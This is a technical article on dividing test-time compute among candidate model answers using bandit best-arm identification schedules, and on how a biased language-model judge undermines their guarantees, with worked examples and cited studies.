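# Allocating inference compute among candidates when the reward signal is biased

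## The allocation problem and the two kinds of scoring error

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it gives different answers to the same question on different runs. Developers use this variation by having the model write many answers, rating them automatically, and returning one that rates well. The computing power used for answering rather than training is called inference compute or test-time compute. Hard problems can require a lot of it, and someone has to decide how to divide it among the answers, because tokens used on a hopeless answer are no longer available for a promising one.

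Statisticians have studied a closely related problem since the 1950s. Best-arm identification, a branch of bandit theory, is the study of how to find the best of several options when each measurement is noisy, and it includes rules for dropping weak options early. Its guarantees depend on the assumption that more measurement brings the estimate closer to the truth. Automatic raters of text often violate that assumption because they repeat some mistakes every time they score the same answer.

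### One problem, 128 solutions

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B write 128 solutions to a problem from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. The problem gives three equations in positive numbers x, y and z and asks for the smallest possible value of their product. The equations allow two values, 576 and 1/576, so the answer is 1/576. Of the 128 solutions, 45 reached this answer and 67 gave 576, which follows from assuming without justification that x, y and z all exceed 1. A majority vote would return the wrong answer, so the system needs some way to read the solutions and tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

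That is the job of the scorer. It may be a reward model (a network trained to output a number for quality), a verifier, a value network that predicts how an unfinished answer will turn out, or a language-model judge that reads an answer and writes a rating. In this case GPT-OSS-20B rated its own solutions, with 10 as the highest rating. Each solution is a candidate, and its rating is a proxy score, a substitute for the true quality μ that the designer wants. Here μ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one.

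Compute goes into both writing and judging:

cost = N × (price of writing one candidate) + J × (price of one judge call)

where N is the number of candidates and J the number of judge calls. Rating every candidate M times, one at a time, takes J = M × N calls. Buvanesh and colleagues price GPT-OSS-20B at $0.03 per million tokens read and $0.10 per million written. Suppose, for round numbers, that a solution runs to 10,000 tokens and that a judge call reads 2,000 tokens and writes 3,000. Then 128 solutions cost about 13 cents and one round of judging costs about 4.6 cents, so three rounds of judging cost roughly as much as all the writing.

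Real systems go much further than three rounds. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes a search for proofs of olympiad problems that starts with 64 candidate proofs and runs 64 separate verifications of each, 4,096 in total, before revising any. The search then keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average score, writes improved versions of them, and repeats the cycle up to 16 times. It divides the initial verifications evenly, so a proof that fails its first ten checks still gets the other 54.

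A schedule, the rule that decides which candidates receive more compute and when, could move those 54 checks to a closer contender. Most schedules do this by pruning, or permanently dropping a candidate before the budget runs out. Best-of-N, the simplest method, doesn't prune. It completes all N responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

### The same problem as a bandit

*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) defines a bandit model as a collection of arms, each of which is a probability distribution with its own mean. At every step, an agent chooses an arm and receives one independent draw from it. A strategy consists of rules for which arm to sample next, when to stop, and which arm to recommend.

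Each candidate is an arm, each evaluation of a candidate is a pull, the candidate's mean proxy score is the mean reward, and the budget is the number of pulls the system can make. The gap, written Δ, is the difference in true quality between the best candidate and another one. Small gaps make the problem hard because separating two nearly equal candidates takes many noisy measurements.

Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, use almost the same mapping, with each prompt-response pair as an arm and each call to the judge as a pull. They want an accurate score for every pair, so they send extra calls to the pairs whose ratings vary most. A system that needs only the winner can instead leave a clearly bad candidate with a rough score and concentrate its calls on the contenders.

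There is more than one way to choose the arms and pulls. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) treats whole questions as the arms and each newly generated response as a pull. Its method shifts compute from questions that already have a good answer to the rest, which improved accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by up to 11 percentage points. Pruning candidates instead divides compute among answers to one question. The paper also assumes a "sufficiently accurate" scorer, so it sets aside the problem of a biased one.

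Bandit theorists pursue two goals. In the fixed-budget setting, the number of pulls is set in advance, and the strategy should minimize the probability of a wrong recommendation. This setting fits a chatbot that must reply within ten seconds. In the fixed-confidence setting, the designer chooses a tolerable error probability δ, say 5%, and the strategy should guarantee an error probability of at most δ with as few pulls as possible on average. This setting better fits an overnight search for a proof. The system of Shao and colleagues has a similar stopping rule, since it halts early when a proof passes all 64 verifications, but the number 64 was not derived from a chosen δ.

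The standard definitions assume a single best arm, but the tournament problem had 45 equally correct solutions, so no amount of sampling can single out one as the best. Theorists deal with ties by accepting any arm whose mean is within a tolerance ε of the best. That is the natural goal for a designer who wants a correct answer and doesn't need a particular one.

### What one more pull buys

In the theory, a pull is an independent draw from the same distribution. Several operations in an inference system could serve as a pull, and they reduce different errors.

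A deterministic reward model maps a text to a number in one pass, so scoring the same text again yields the same number. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, give this as the reason why such models mostly gain nothing from repeated sampling. After one pull per candidate, the system has every proxy score exactly, and further pulls cannot reduce the remaining error. A language-model judge can give different verdicts on the same input even at temperature zero, the setting that always takes the most probable next word. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges at that setting ten times on identical inputs through a commercial cloud service, and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge.

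Bandit theory fits best when the judge is randomized. Each call produces different reasoning and perhaps a different rating, and the average rating converges over many calls. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, one successful and one failed. The judge ranked the successful attempt first 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% with sixteen. In one pair, two attempts to speed up a database query, it ranked the right one higher in 77 of 100 separate evaluations, so a majority vote over a few dozen calls would almost always get that pair right. Across all pairs, however, the gains diminished with more evaluations, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to errors on harder examples that the repeated evaluations share.

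Another way to score an unfinished response is to use rollouts, in which the model continues the response several times and the scores of the finished versions are averaged. This averages out the luck of a single continuation and estimates how well responses that begin this way tend to score. Each pull takes more compute than another call to the judge because the model has to write new text, and the estimate inherits any error the scorer makes on finished work. Suppose a half-written solution to the tournament problem has just assumed that x, y and z all exceed 1. Most of its continuations would end at 576, and if the judge gave each of them full marks, the rollout scores would agree with one another but be wrong.

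The last option is to write more of the candidate and score it again. Ratings at 2,000 and 4,000 tokens measure two different texts, so their average doesn't estimate the quality of either. Scores of unfinished work also tend to rise as the work proceeds, even when the attempt eventually fails. Kwok and colleagues found that the position of a step in an agent's run and the judge's score up to that step had a rank correlation of 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed ones. This rise can distort pruning based on partial scores, a risk that doesn't arise when a finished text is judged repeatedly.

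### Noise and bias

All this can be put in one line. Write the score of candidate i on its t-th evaluation as

Xᵢ,ₜ = μᵢ + bᵢ + εᵢ,ₜ

Here μᵢ is true quality on the scorer's scale. The noise εᵢ,ₜ averages to zero over repeated evaluations of the same candidate, while the bias bᵢ remains. Averaging n independent evaluations divides the noise variance by n, so the average score approaches μᵢ + bᵢ as n grows. Saha and colleagues assume that the error has mean zero, which is equivalent to setting every bᵢ to zero.

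When the bias is large enough, more sampling can make choosing the worse candidate more likely. Suppose candidate A deserves an 8 and candidate B a 7, but the judge overrates B by 1.5 points, and every rating has normally distributed noise with standard deviation 2. The proxy gap, the difference in mean proxy score, is then 0.5 in favor of B. B has the higher average rating about 57% of the time after one evaluation each, 92% after 64, and more than 99% after 256.

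The tournament problem provides an extreme example of bias with almost no noise. Buvanesh and colleagues took one of the solutions that ended at 576 and had the judge rate it alone 20 times. It received a 10 nineteen times and a 9 once, a bias covering nearly the whole scale. When the judge rated the same solution in random groups of four, it gave a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 trials, apparently because a rival answer exposed the faulty assumption. This is a single, well-chosen example, but it shows that bias depends on the whole scoring procedure, including the model, the prompt and anything else the judge sees. Changing the procedure can therefore shift a bias that repeated scoring would leave intact. Group scoring also complicates bandit methods, because a candidate's mean score depends on the other candidates in its group and may change when rivals are pruned.

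*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports the same pattern in three trials on 21 proofs, where ordinary language-model verifiers repeatedly accepted the same invalid proofs. A single judge can also be both noisy and biased. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two older OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. One of the two models also favored whichever response came first on 21 of 29 questions. About 11 repetitions were enough for a majority vote to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability, but that verdict may still be wrong.

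"Bias" has a second meaning in this literature, which Buvanesh and colleagues define for rankings. They take the probability p that a wrong solution outscores a right one and split it into a squared bias, p², and a variance, p(1 − p). Bias in this sense falls at first as judge calls accumulate, because averaging corrects the pairs that only noise had put in the wrong order. The remaining bias comes from pairs where the wrong solution has the higher mean score, which is bias in the sense of bᵢ. Extrapolating from 20 rounds of scoring, Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the ranking error if the rounds went on indefinitely.

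### Four kinds of bias

How much harm a bias does depends on how it varies from candidate to candidate and over time.

A shift that is the same for all candidates, such as a strict judge taking a point off every score, doesn't change their ranking. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models rated one another's answers. Gemini 3 Flash gave the five models an average rating near 9.0 out of 10, and GPT-5.2 gave them one near 7.6. Either judge could still order candidates well. *Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits* (Kim, 2026) studies a bandit version of this case, in which rewards contain an unknown baseline shift and the goal is to find the best arm. The shift does matter if the system compares scores with a fixed pass mark, or if it sends some candidates to the lenient judge and others to the strict one.

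A shift in score that differs between candidates can change their ranking, as when a judge favors longer responses. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures this bias by adding harmless padding to responses. Its index of length favoritism is 0.547 for a small judge and roughly 0.13 for stronger ones, so stronger judges reduce the bias but do not remove it. A judge's preference for its own answers can also change the ranking. In the data of Zhu and colleagues, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B rated its own answers level with those of the best of the five models, while the panel as a whole ranked it last.

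Some biases fade as the response is completed. A judge may mark down a half-written proof for lacking a conclusion, and the penalty disappears once the conclusion is there. Waiting for more of the proof removes this bias, but repeating the evaluation at the halfway point does not. The bias does the most harm when candidates advance at different speeds, since a careful solution that sets up its definitions first will look worse at 2,000 tokens than a hasty one. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) models a related situation, in which a cheap judge starts out biased and becomes less so with each further query, rather than as the response gets longer.

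The last kind of error is rare but large. The scorer is right about nearly everything but gives full marks to a nearly empty response. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, collects cases in which language-model verifiers accept a stock opening phrase as a correct answer. Such an error barely changes the scorer's average accuracy, but a search for the highest score is quite likely to find it. If each candidate has a 0.1% chance of triggering the error, a pool of 128 has about a 12% chance of containing at least one that does.

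A bandit algorithm that works as intended finds the candidate with the highest mean proxy score, μᵢ + bᵢ, but the designer wanted the one with the highest μᵢ. A shift shared by all candidates doesn't change which one ranks first, but the other three kinds of bias can. So for any schedule that prunes candidates, such as racing, successive elimination or halving, the central question is which of its guarantees assume that the scorer's errors are only noise.

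## Standard schedules and what they guarantee when scores are only noisy

Suppose every bias bᵢ is zero, so that a candidate's average rating approaches its true quality with more evaluations. Theorists know a lot about this case. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea of dropping weak options during sampling to a 1964 paper by Paulson. Later researchers worked out how many measurements such schedules need and how often they return the wrong option.

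Let K be the number of candidates and T the total number of evaluations, with ratings rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Our running example has eight candidates and 96 evaluations. In a "mixed pool", the best candidate has a true score of 8 out of 10, one close rival has a 7, and six weak candidates have a 5, so the gaps are 0.1 and 0.3 after rescaling. In a "close pool", the best candidate still has an 8, but all seven rivals have a 7. Each rating has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points out of 10.

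### Uniform allocation

The simplest schedule divides T evaluations equally among K candidates and returns the one with the highest average score. With 96 evaluations and eight candidates, each candidate gets 12.

Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, limits how far such an average is likely to stray. If n independent scores lie between 0 and 1 and have mean μ, their average X̄ satisfies

P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ r) ≤ 2·exp(−2nr²)

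After 12 evaluations, for example, the probability that the average is off by 0.3 or more is at most 23%. The inequality holds for every distribution on that range, so the bound is loose for a judge whose ratings vary little.

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning Problems*, use Hoeffding's inequality to analyze uniform allocation. A candidate that is more than ε worse than the best can win only if its average is at least ε/2 too high or the best candidate's average is at least ε/2 too low. Giving every candidate (2/ε²)·ln(2K/δ) evaluations keeps the probability of choosing such a candidate below δ. For eight candidates, a tolerance of 0.1 and an error probability of 5%, this means 1,154 evaluations each, or 9,232 in all.

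Most of that effort is wasted in the mixed pool, where far fewer ratings would identify the six weak candidates. Uniform allocation has to measure every candidate as precisely as the closest pair requires, so the number of ratings it needs grows with K/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap.

### Racing and successive elimination

*Hoeffding Races* (Maron and Moore, 1993) presents a method for choosing among dozens of prediction models without testing each one on every data point. At each step, the method picks a data point at random, tests all surviving models on it, and updates each model's average error. It then puts a confidence interval around each average and drops any model whose lowest plausible error is above the leader's highest plausible error. The race ends when one model is left. If the data run out first, the method returns all the survivors.

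Successive elimination, due to Even-Dar and colleagues, applies the same idea to a contest with no fixed end. It evaluates every surviving candidate once per round and drops those that trail the leader by too much. Hoeffding's inequality determines how much is too much. For round t, set

rₜ = √( ln(4Kt²/δ) / (2t) )

Substituting rₜ into the inequality shows that one candidate's average misses its true quality by rₜ or more with probability at most δ/(2Kt²). The schedule checks K candidates in every round, and the union bound says that the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the probabilities of each miss. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64, the sum over all rounds is less than δ/K for each candidate and less than δ for all K together. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every average stays within rₜ of true quality in every round.

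When that holds, the leader's average exceeds its true quality by at most rₜ, and the best candidate's average falls short by at most rₜ. The leader is no better than the best candidate, so it can't be ahead by more than 2rₜ. This gives the elimination rule:

drop candidate i if (leader's average) − (average of i) > 2rₜ

The best candidate survives this rule with probability greater than 1 − δ. The observed average of a candidate with gap Δᵢ trails the best candidate's by at least Δᵢ − 2rₜ, so the rule removes it once rₜ falls below Δᵢ/4, which takes about (8/Δᵢ²)·ln(4Kt²/δ) rounds. Even-Dar and colleagues use the same argument with a slightly wider margin. Maron and Moore know the maximum number of rounds N beforehand, so they divide δ by N × K and don't need the t² term.

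The guarantee requires more evaluations than a system can make if it is limited to a dozen judge calls per candidate. With eight candidates and δ = 5%, the margin 2rₜ stays above 1 until round 26. Scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so before then the rule couldn't drop a candidate that scored 0 every time, even if another scored 1 every time. Reaching round 26 takes 208 evaluations. A dozen calls per candidate is only 96, so successive elimination does exactly what uniform allocation does on that budget.

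### How many evaluations the problem requires

Successive elimination evaluates candidate i roughly 1/Δᵢ² times, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. The total is governed by

H = Σ 1/Δᵢ²

where the sum runs over all candidates except the best. The square arises because averaging n ratings divides the noise by √n, so halving the gap quadruples the number of ratings needed to see it.

No schedule can avoid this sum in the fixed-confidence setting. Chen and Li (2015), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification*, cite a lower bound by Mannor and Tsitsiklis showing that any procedure that is right with probability at least 1 − δ on every problem needs, on average, at least on the order of H·ln(1/δ) evaluations. The best procedures come very close to this bound. The remaining gap involves logarithms of logarithms, and Chen and Li prove that part of it is unavoidable.

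Adaptive schedules help most when H is well below K/Δ², the corresponding figure for uniform allocation. K/Δ² is 800 in both pools, while H is about 167 in the mixed pool and 700 in the close pool. Dropping candidates early therefore saves much more compute when the gaps are unequal than when the candidates are nearly equal.

Maron and Moore's experiments show the same contrast. On a robot-control problem with 95 models, racing needed 15,637 tests, compared with 92,340 for full testing, and left only six models. On a problem about billiard shots, 75 of 95 models survived, and racing reduced the number of tests only from 24,605 to 22,095. On all six of their problems, the survivors included the model that full testing would have picked.

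A tie for best is a more serious difficulty because it makes H infinite. *Fixing the Loose Brake* (2024) proves that successive elimination can, with constant probability, run forever. For instance, a tie among the runners-up may keep the procedure sampling indefinitely if unlucky scores eliminate the best candidate and leave only the two that are tied. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the 1 − δ of runs in which the averages stay within their confidence bounds.

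Accepting any candidate within ε of the best avoids both problems. Even-Dar and colleagues suggest a version that also stops when each of the k survivors has received on the order of (1/ε²)·ln(k/δ) evaluations, and returns the leader.

### LUCB

Elimination is permanent, so a good candidate that has bad luck at the wrong moment can't recover. LUCB, short for "lower and upper confidence bounds", doesn't eliminate anything. Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues (2012), in *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits*, designed it to find the best m options. To find a single best candidate, it works as follows:

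1. Evaluate every candidate once.
2. Put a confidence interval around each average, narrower for candidates with more evaluations.
3. Take the candidate with the highest average (the leader) and, among the others, the one whose interval reaches highest (the challenger).
4. If the top of the challenger's interval is less than ε above the bottom of the leader's, stop and return the leader.
5. Otherwise evaluate both once more and go back to step 2.

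LUCB evaluates the leader and the challenger next because they are the pair most likely to cause a mistake. A candidate with a few unlucky early ratings drops in the ranking but keeps a wide interval. As the other intervals shrink, its upper end may become the highest, and LUCB then evaluates it again.

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove that the average number of evaluations, including runs that end in a mistake, is of order H·log(H/δ). When computing H, they replace gaps smaller than ε/2 with ε/2 so that ties don't make the bound infinite. They doubt that elimination procedures can match this bound, because a run that has wrongly dropped the best candidate may take a very long time to finish.

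Jamieson and Nowak (2014), in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, simulated elimination and LUCB on six candidates with evenly spaced means. Elimination removed the candidates one at a time, and for a long time its sampling pattern showed little about which was best. LUCB soon concentrated its samples on the leading candidates. However, LUCB picks only two candidates per step, so it makes poor use of hardware that could run hundreds of judge calls in parallel.

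### Schedules for a fixed budget

With a fixed budget, a schedule can't wait for confidence intervals to separate, so it makes its cuts at set times.

Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed successive rejects, which divides the budget into K − 1 phases. Within a phase it evaluates the survivors equally often, and at the end it drops the one with the lowest average. By the end of phase k, each survivor has received a total of

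nₖ = (T − K) / (λ·(K + 1 − k)) evaluations, rounded up

where λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. For eight candidates, λ is about 2.2. With a budget of 96, the schedule drops the first candidate after 5 evaluations and the next ones after 6, 7, 8, 10 and 14, while the two finalists get 20 each. The total is 90, and rounding leaves six evaluations unspent.

The error bound depends on a relative of H. Number the candidates from best to worst and define

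H₂ = max over i ≥ 2 of i/Δᵢ²

This is never more than twice H and never less than H/ln(2K). Audibert and colleagues prove that successive rejects returns the wrong candidate with probability at most

(K(K − 1)/2) · exp(−(T − K)/(λH₂))

In phase k, at least one of the k worst candidates remains, so the schedule can drop the best candidate only if the best candidate's average score is no higher than that one's. The phases are long enough that every remaining candidate has been evaluated enough times by then to make this unlikely. A union bound over phases and rivals completes the proof.

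Audibert and colleagues tested the method in seven artificial settings, with budgets roughly equal to H. It made clearly fewer errors than uniform allocation and Hoeffding races in all seven. They also point out that the rigid phases are a weakness, because a survivor that has obviously fallen behind still receives its share until the phase ends.

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced sequential halving, which makes fewer and larger cuts. It splits the budget equally over log₂K rounds, evaluates the survivors equally within each round, and keeps the better half. For eight candidates and 96 evaluations, each of the three rounds has 32 evaluations to spend:

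| Round | Candidates | New evaluations each | Total each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 16 | 28 |

The two finalists get 28 evaluations each, compared with 12 under uniform allocation. The extra evaluations come from the four candidates eliminated after the first round, which get only 4 each. The two eliminated after the second round get 12 each, the same as under uniform allocation.

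In the mixed pool, the close rival has a higher average than the best candidate 11% of the time after 12 evaluations each, but only 3% of the time after 28. Uniform allocation therefore fails about 11% of the time. Halving fails less than 4% of the time if it keeps all the scores, including the times it eliminates the best candidate in an earlier round. In the close pool, halving has almost no advantage, as expected from the values of H. Uniform allocation fails about 37% of the time, and halving about 34% if each round uses only its new scores. Keeping the old scores should lower halving's failure rate a little.

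### Why one round rarely drops the best candidate

Discarding half the field after four evaluations is less risky than it may seem, because the best candidate only has to finish the opening round in the top half, not first. In a field of eight, it is eliminated only if at least four of its seven rivals overtake it. In the close pool, any particular rival has a 24% chance of being ahead after four evaluations, while the best candidate has an 18% chance of landing in the bottom half. In the mixed pool, the chance of elimination is below 1%, because at least three weak candidates would have to overtake it.

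The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose m candidates remain, and each receives n = T/(m·log₂K) new evaluations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a rival with gap Δ gets a higher average than the best candidate with probability at most exp(−nΔ²/2). The top quarter of the survivors by true quality contains i = m/4 candidates, including the best. If the best candidate lands in the bottom half, at least m/2 rivals must rank above it. Fewer than m/4 of them can come from the top quarter, so more than a third of the other 3m/4 candidates must rank above it.

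Each of those others has a gap of at least Δᵢ₊₁, so the expected share that overtakes is at most exp(−nΔᵢ₊₁²/2). Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity reaches three times its mean or more at most a third of the time. More generally, the chance of reaching any level is at most the mean divided by that level. The chance that a third or more of the rivals overtake is therefore at most 3·exp(−nΔᵢ₊₁²/2). Substituting n = T/(4i·log₂K) and the definition of H₂ gives at most 3·exp(−T/(8·H₂·log₂K)) for the round. When only two candidates remain, the bound for a single rival is already small enough. Adding up the log₂K rounds gives the bound of Karnin and colleagues:

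P(wrong candidate) ≤ 3·log₂K · exp(−T/(8·H₂·log₂K))

The bound is useful for comparing problems and budgets but is too loose to be of much use for a run of 96 evaluations. In the mixed pool, H₂ is 200 and the formula gives 8.8, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 5% would take about 25,000 evaluations. The bound for successive rejects needs about 2,800, mainly because its proof has smaller losses in the constants. Part of the looseness comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for scores that jump between 0 and 1, whereas the noise in the example has a standard deviation of only 0.2 on that scale.

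Constant factors matter in practice too. Karnin and colleagues also proposed exponential-gap elimination, a fixed-confidence procedure whose guarantee was the best known at the time. When Jamieson and Nowak simulated it, its constants were so large that it barely outperformed sampling every option in turn with a good stopping rule. Sequential halving avoids this overhead and has no parameters to tune, which helps explain why designers have adapted it to unfinished responses and to tree search.

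### The price of not knowing the gaps

Both fixed-budget bounds have a factor of order log K in the denominator of the exponent. Many researchers expected a better schedule to remove it and reach an error of order exp(−T/H), in line with the fixed-confidence results.

Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that no schedule can do this on every problem. For any strategy, when the budget and the difficulty are large enough, there is a problem on which its error probability is at least

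(1/6) · exp(−400·T/(log(K)·H))

The proof uses K related problems, each with a different best option. Even a strategy that is given the full list, and only has to identify which problem it is running on, can't beat the bound on all of them. The difficulty of that problem is still unknown, so the strategy can't be set to divide the budget correctly between removing weak options and separating strong ones. With a good upper bound on H, it could avoid the extra factor.

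Successive rejects is therefore optimal up to constants in the exponent. A fixed-budget schedule may need a budget larger by a factor of order log K, which is 2.1 for 8 candidates and 4.9 for 128. Because of the constant 400, the formula describes growth rates and can't forecast results for any particular system. The penalty is greatest when many candidates are nearly as good as the best, which is common when a capable model writes all of them.

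### Where the proofs need unbiased scores

All of these guarantees require the average score to concentrate around true quality, and each proof uses this assumption in one identifiable step.

| Procedure | Step that uses the assumption |
|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | A candidate more than ε worse wins only if some average is at least ε/2 away from true quality |
| Hoeffding races | With high probability, every interval contains true quality in every round |
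| Successive elimination | With high probability, every average stays within rₜ of μᵢ in every round |
| Successive rejects | A rival with gap Δᵢ is ahead after n evaluations with probability at most exp(−nΔᵢ²) |
| Sequential halving | A rival with gap Δᵢ is ahead after n new evaluations with probability at most exp(−nΔᵢ²/2) |
| LUCB | It returns a candidate more than ε worse than the best only if true quality lies outside some interval |

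The substitution is especially easy to see in the proof for successive rejects. Audibert and colleagues start from the event that a rival's average is at least as high as the best candidate's. They subtract each candidate's mean from its average, which leaves only noise, and conclude that the combined noise must be at least as large as the gap Δᵢ. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the probability of that much noise.

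The inequality concerns the expected score. Bandit papers don't distinguish this from true quality, because they define the best arm as the one with the highest expected reward. (Even-Dar and colleagues call an arm's mean its "bias", as in a biased coin.) For a language-model judge, the expected score is μᵢ + bᵢ. Replacing it with μᵢ in any row of the table is valid only if bᵢ is zero, or if every candidate has the same bias and the procedure depends only on differences between scores.

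## What a fixed bias does to those guarantees

When the bias differs between candidates, candidate i has mean proxy score mᵢ = μᵢ + bᵢ. The proofs for uniform allocation, racing, elimination, halving and LUCB require only that average ratings concentrate around a fixed number, so they remain valid with mᵢ in place of μᵢ. Successive elimination returns the candidate with the highest mean proxy score with probability at least 1 − δ. The error bound for sequential halving limits the chance of missing that candidate, with H₂ computed from the gaps in mᵢ instead of μᵢ.

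The proxy gaps also determine how long the search takes. With an unbiased judge, the mixed pool had a difficulty H of about 167. If the judge overrates the close rival by 1.5 points, the mean ratings become 8.5 for the rival, 8 for the best candidate and 5 for the other six, and H rises to about 449. If the judge overrates the rival by 2.5 points, H falls to 74. A larger bias can therefore make the problem easier, so that the schedule settles on the wrong candidate sooner than it would have found the best one with an unbiased judge.

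### The 2L limit

Let L be a number that no candidate's bias exceeds in absolute value. If the best candidate has bias b* and a rival with gap Δ has bias b, the best candidate's lead in mean proxy score is

Δ + b* − b ≥ Δ − 2L

In the worst case, the scorer underrates the best candidate by L and overrates a rival by L. If the gap Δ in their true quality is more than 2L, the best candidate still scores higher. So a schedule that finds the candidate with the highest proxy score loses at most 2L of true quality, and one that finds a candidate within ε of it loses at most 2L + ε.

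In *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Best-Arm Identification Under Bounded Systematic Bias*, Qian (2026) tested a search procedure with three simulated scorers on a problem where the best option was worth 10 and the next best 6. With L = 0.5, the procedure always found the best option. With L = 1.5, it did so 76% of the time. The gap of 4 still exceeds 2L = 3, so the failures came from noise and a limited budget. With L = 3, it never found the best option, but its average reward was 5.89, a loss of about 4.1, which is within the limit of 6.

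Another of Qian's experiments tested biases on either side of the Δ/2 threshold, using a route-planning problem with a gap Δ of about 2.91. The simulated scorer subtracted L from the best option's score and added L to the scores of its five closest rivals. At L = 1.17, below the threshold, three search methods still found the best option in 67% to 77% of runs. At L = 1.50, just above it, all three did so in fewer than 47%. The experiment imposes the worst case by design, and a real judge's errors may not consistently favor the closest rivals over the best option.

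A search can require many evaluations even when the gap exceeds 2L. The best candidate's lead in proxy score may be as small as Δ − 2L, and the number of evaluations grows with the inverse square of that lead. With a gap of 0.10, a bias bound of 0.04 can shrink the lead to 0.02 and multiply the evaluations by 25. A bound of 0.049 can multiply them by 2,500. Qian derives a lower bound on the number of evaluations that also grows as 1/(Δ − 2L)².

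However, 2L can overstate the risk of misranking, because only differences in bias affect the order. If every bias lies between +0.05 and +0.15, 2L is 0.30, but no two biases differ by more than 0.10. Subtracting 0.10 from every score would reduce L to 0.05 without changing any ranking. In the extreme case, the baseline shift that Kim studies, all the biases are equal and a suitable regression removes the shift completely.

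The limit also describes the worst pair of errors, and typical pairs may distort the comparison much less. Suppose the biases are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Some will exceed 0.10, so 2L is too large to guarantee the order of two candidates 0.10 apart, but the scorer reverses such a pair only about 8% of the time.

One large error can make the limit useless. The judge that gave near-perfect ratings to a wrong solution of the tournament problem had a bias of almost 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes the limit 2L nearly 2, but two candidates on that scale can differ by at most 1.

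### Two worlds with the same scores

When Δ is 2L or less, the same scores can be consistent with either candidate being the better one. Take two candidates, A and B, whose ratings average 0.75 and 0.78 in the long run, and a scorer whose biases are at most 0.08 in either direction. Both of these worlds fit:

| | True quality of A | Bias of A | True quality of B | Bias of B | Better candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
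| World 1 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.70 | +0.08 | A |
| World 2 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.80 | −0.02 | B |

If the noise is also the same in both worlds, every possible sequence of ratings has the same probability in both. Any rule based on the ratings therefore picks B with the same probability q in both. It is wrong with probability q in World 1 and 1 − q in World 2, so in at least one of them it errs at least half the time, no matter how many ratings it uses.

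A similar pair of worlds exists for every Δ up to 2L. Give the better candidate a bias of −Δ/2 and the worse one a bias of +Δ/2, and their mean scores are equal. Swapping the candidates' true qualities and biases then changes which one is better but leaves the scores as they were. So 2L is the exact threshold for choosing between two candidates. Above it, the proxy's favorite is always the better one. At or below it, no rule that uses only the scores can promise to beat a coin toss. (A designer who wants proof from the scores before dropping a candidate needs a gap above 4L, because bias can hide 2L of a real lead and create a false lead of up to 2L.)

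*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for scorers whose bias has no known limit. In their setting, a company compares chatbots or routing policies by having a language model grade the transcripts. For any selection method that uses only those grades, there are two situations with identical grades but different best options, so the method fails at least half the time in one of them. They warn that more grades can "amplify confidence in the wrong choice", and use human audits to supply the missing information.

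Outside information is also essential in Cheshire and Clémençon (2026), *Best Arm Identification with Biased Contexts*, where the bias comes from unrepresentative test cases. For instance, a system might look best because the test questions are mostly easy, while its users ask mostly hard ones. Cheshire and Clémençon assume that the designer knows some facts about the target cases, such as an average, and use them to reweight the observations. The designer can be confident in an option once it comes out best under every weighting that is still plausible, so the method doesn't always have to find the exact weights.

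### When an efficient schedule does worse

In World 1, the scorer puts A and B in the wrong order, so more ratings make the right choice less likely. Let each rating have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ = 0.2, and suppose the designer rates each candidate n times and picks the higher average. The difference between the two averages has standard deviation σ·√(2/n), so

P(choose A) = Φ( (m_A − m_B) / (σ·√(2/n)) )

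where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares World 1 with an unbiased scorer and with a milder bias, in which B's bias is +0.02 instead of +0.08. A then leads by 0.03 instead of trailing by 0.03.

| Ratings of each candidate | A chosen, no bias | A chosen, World 1 | A chosen, milder bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 42% | 58% |
| 16 | 92% | 34% | 66% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 20% | 80% |
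| 256 | over 99.9% | 4.5% | 95.5% |

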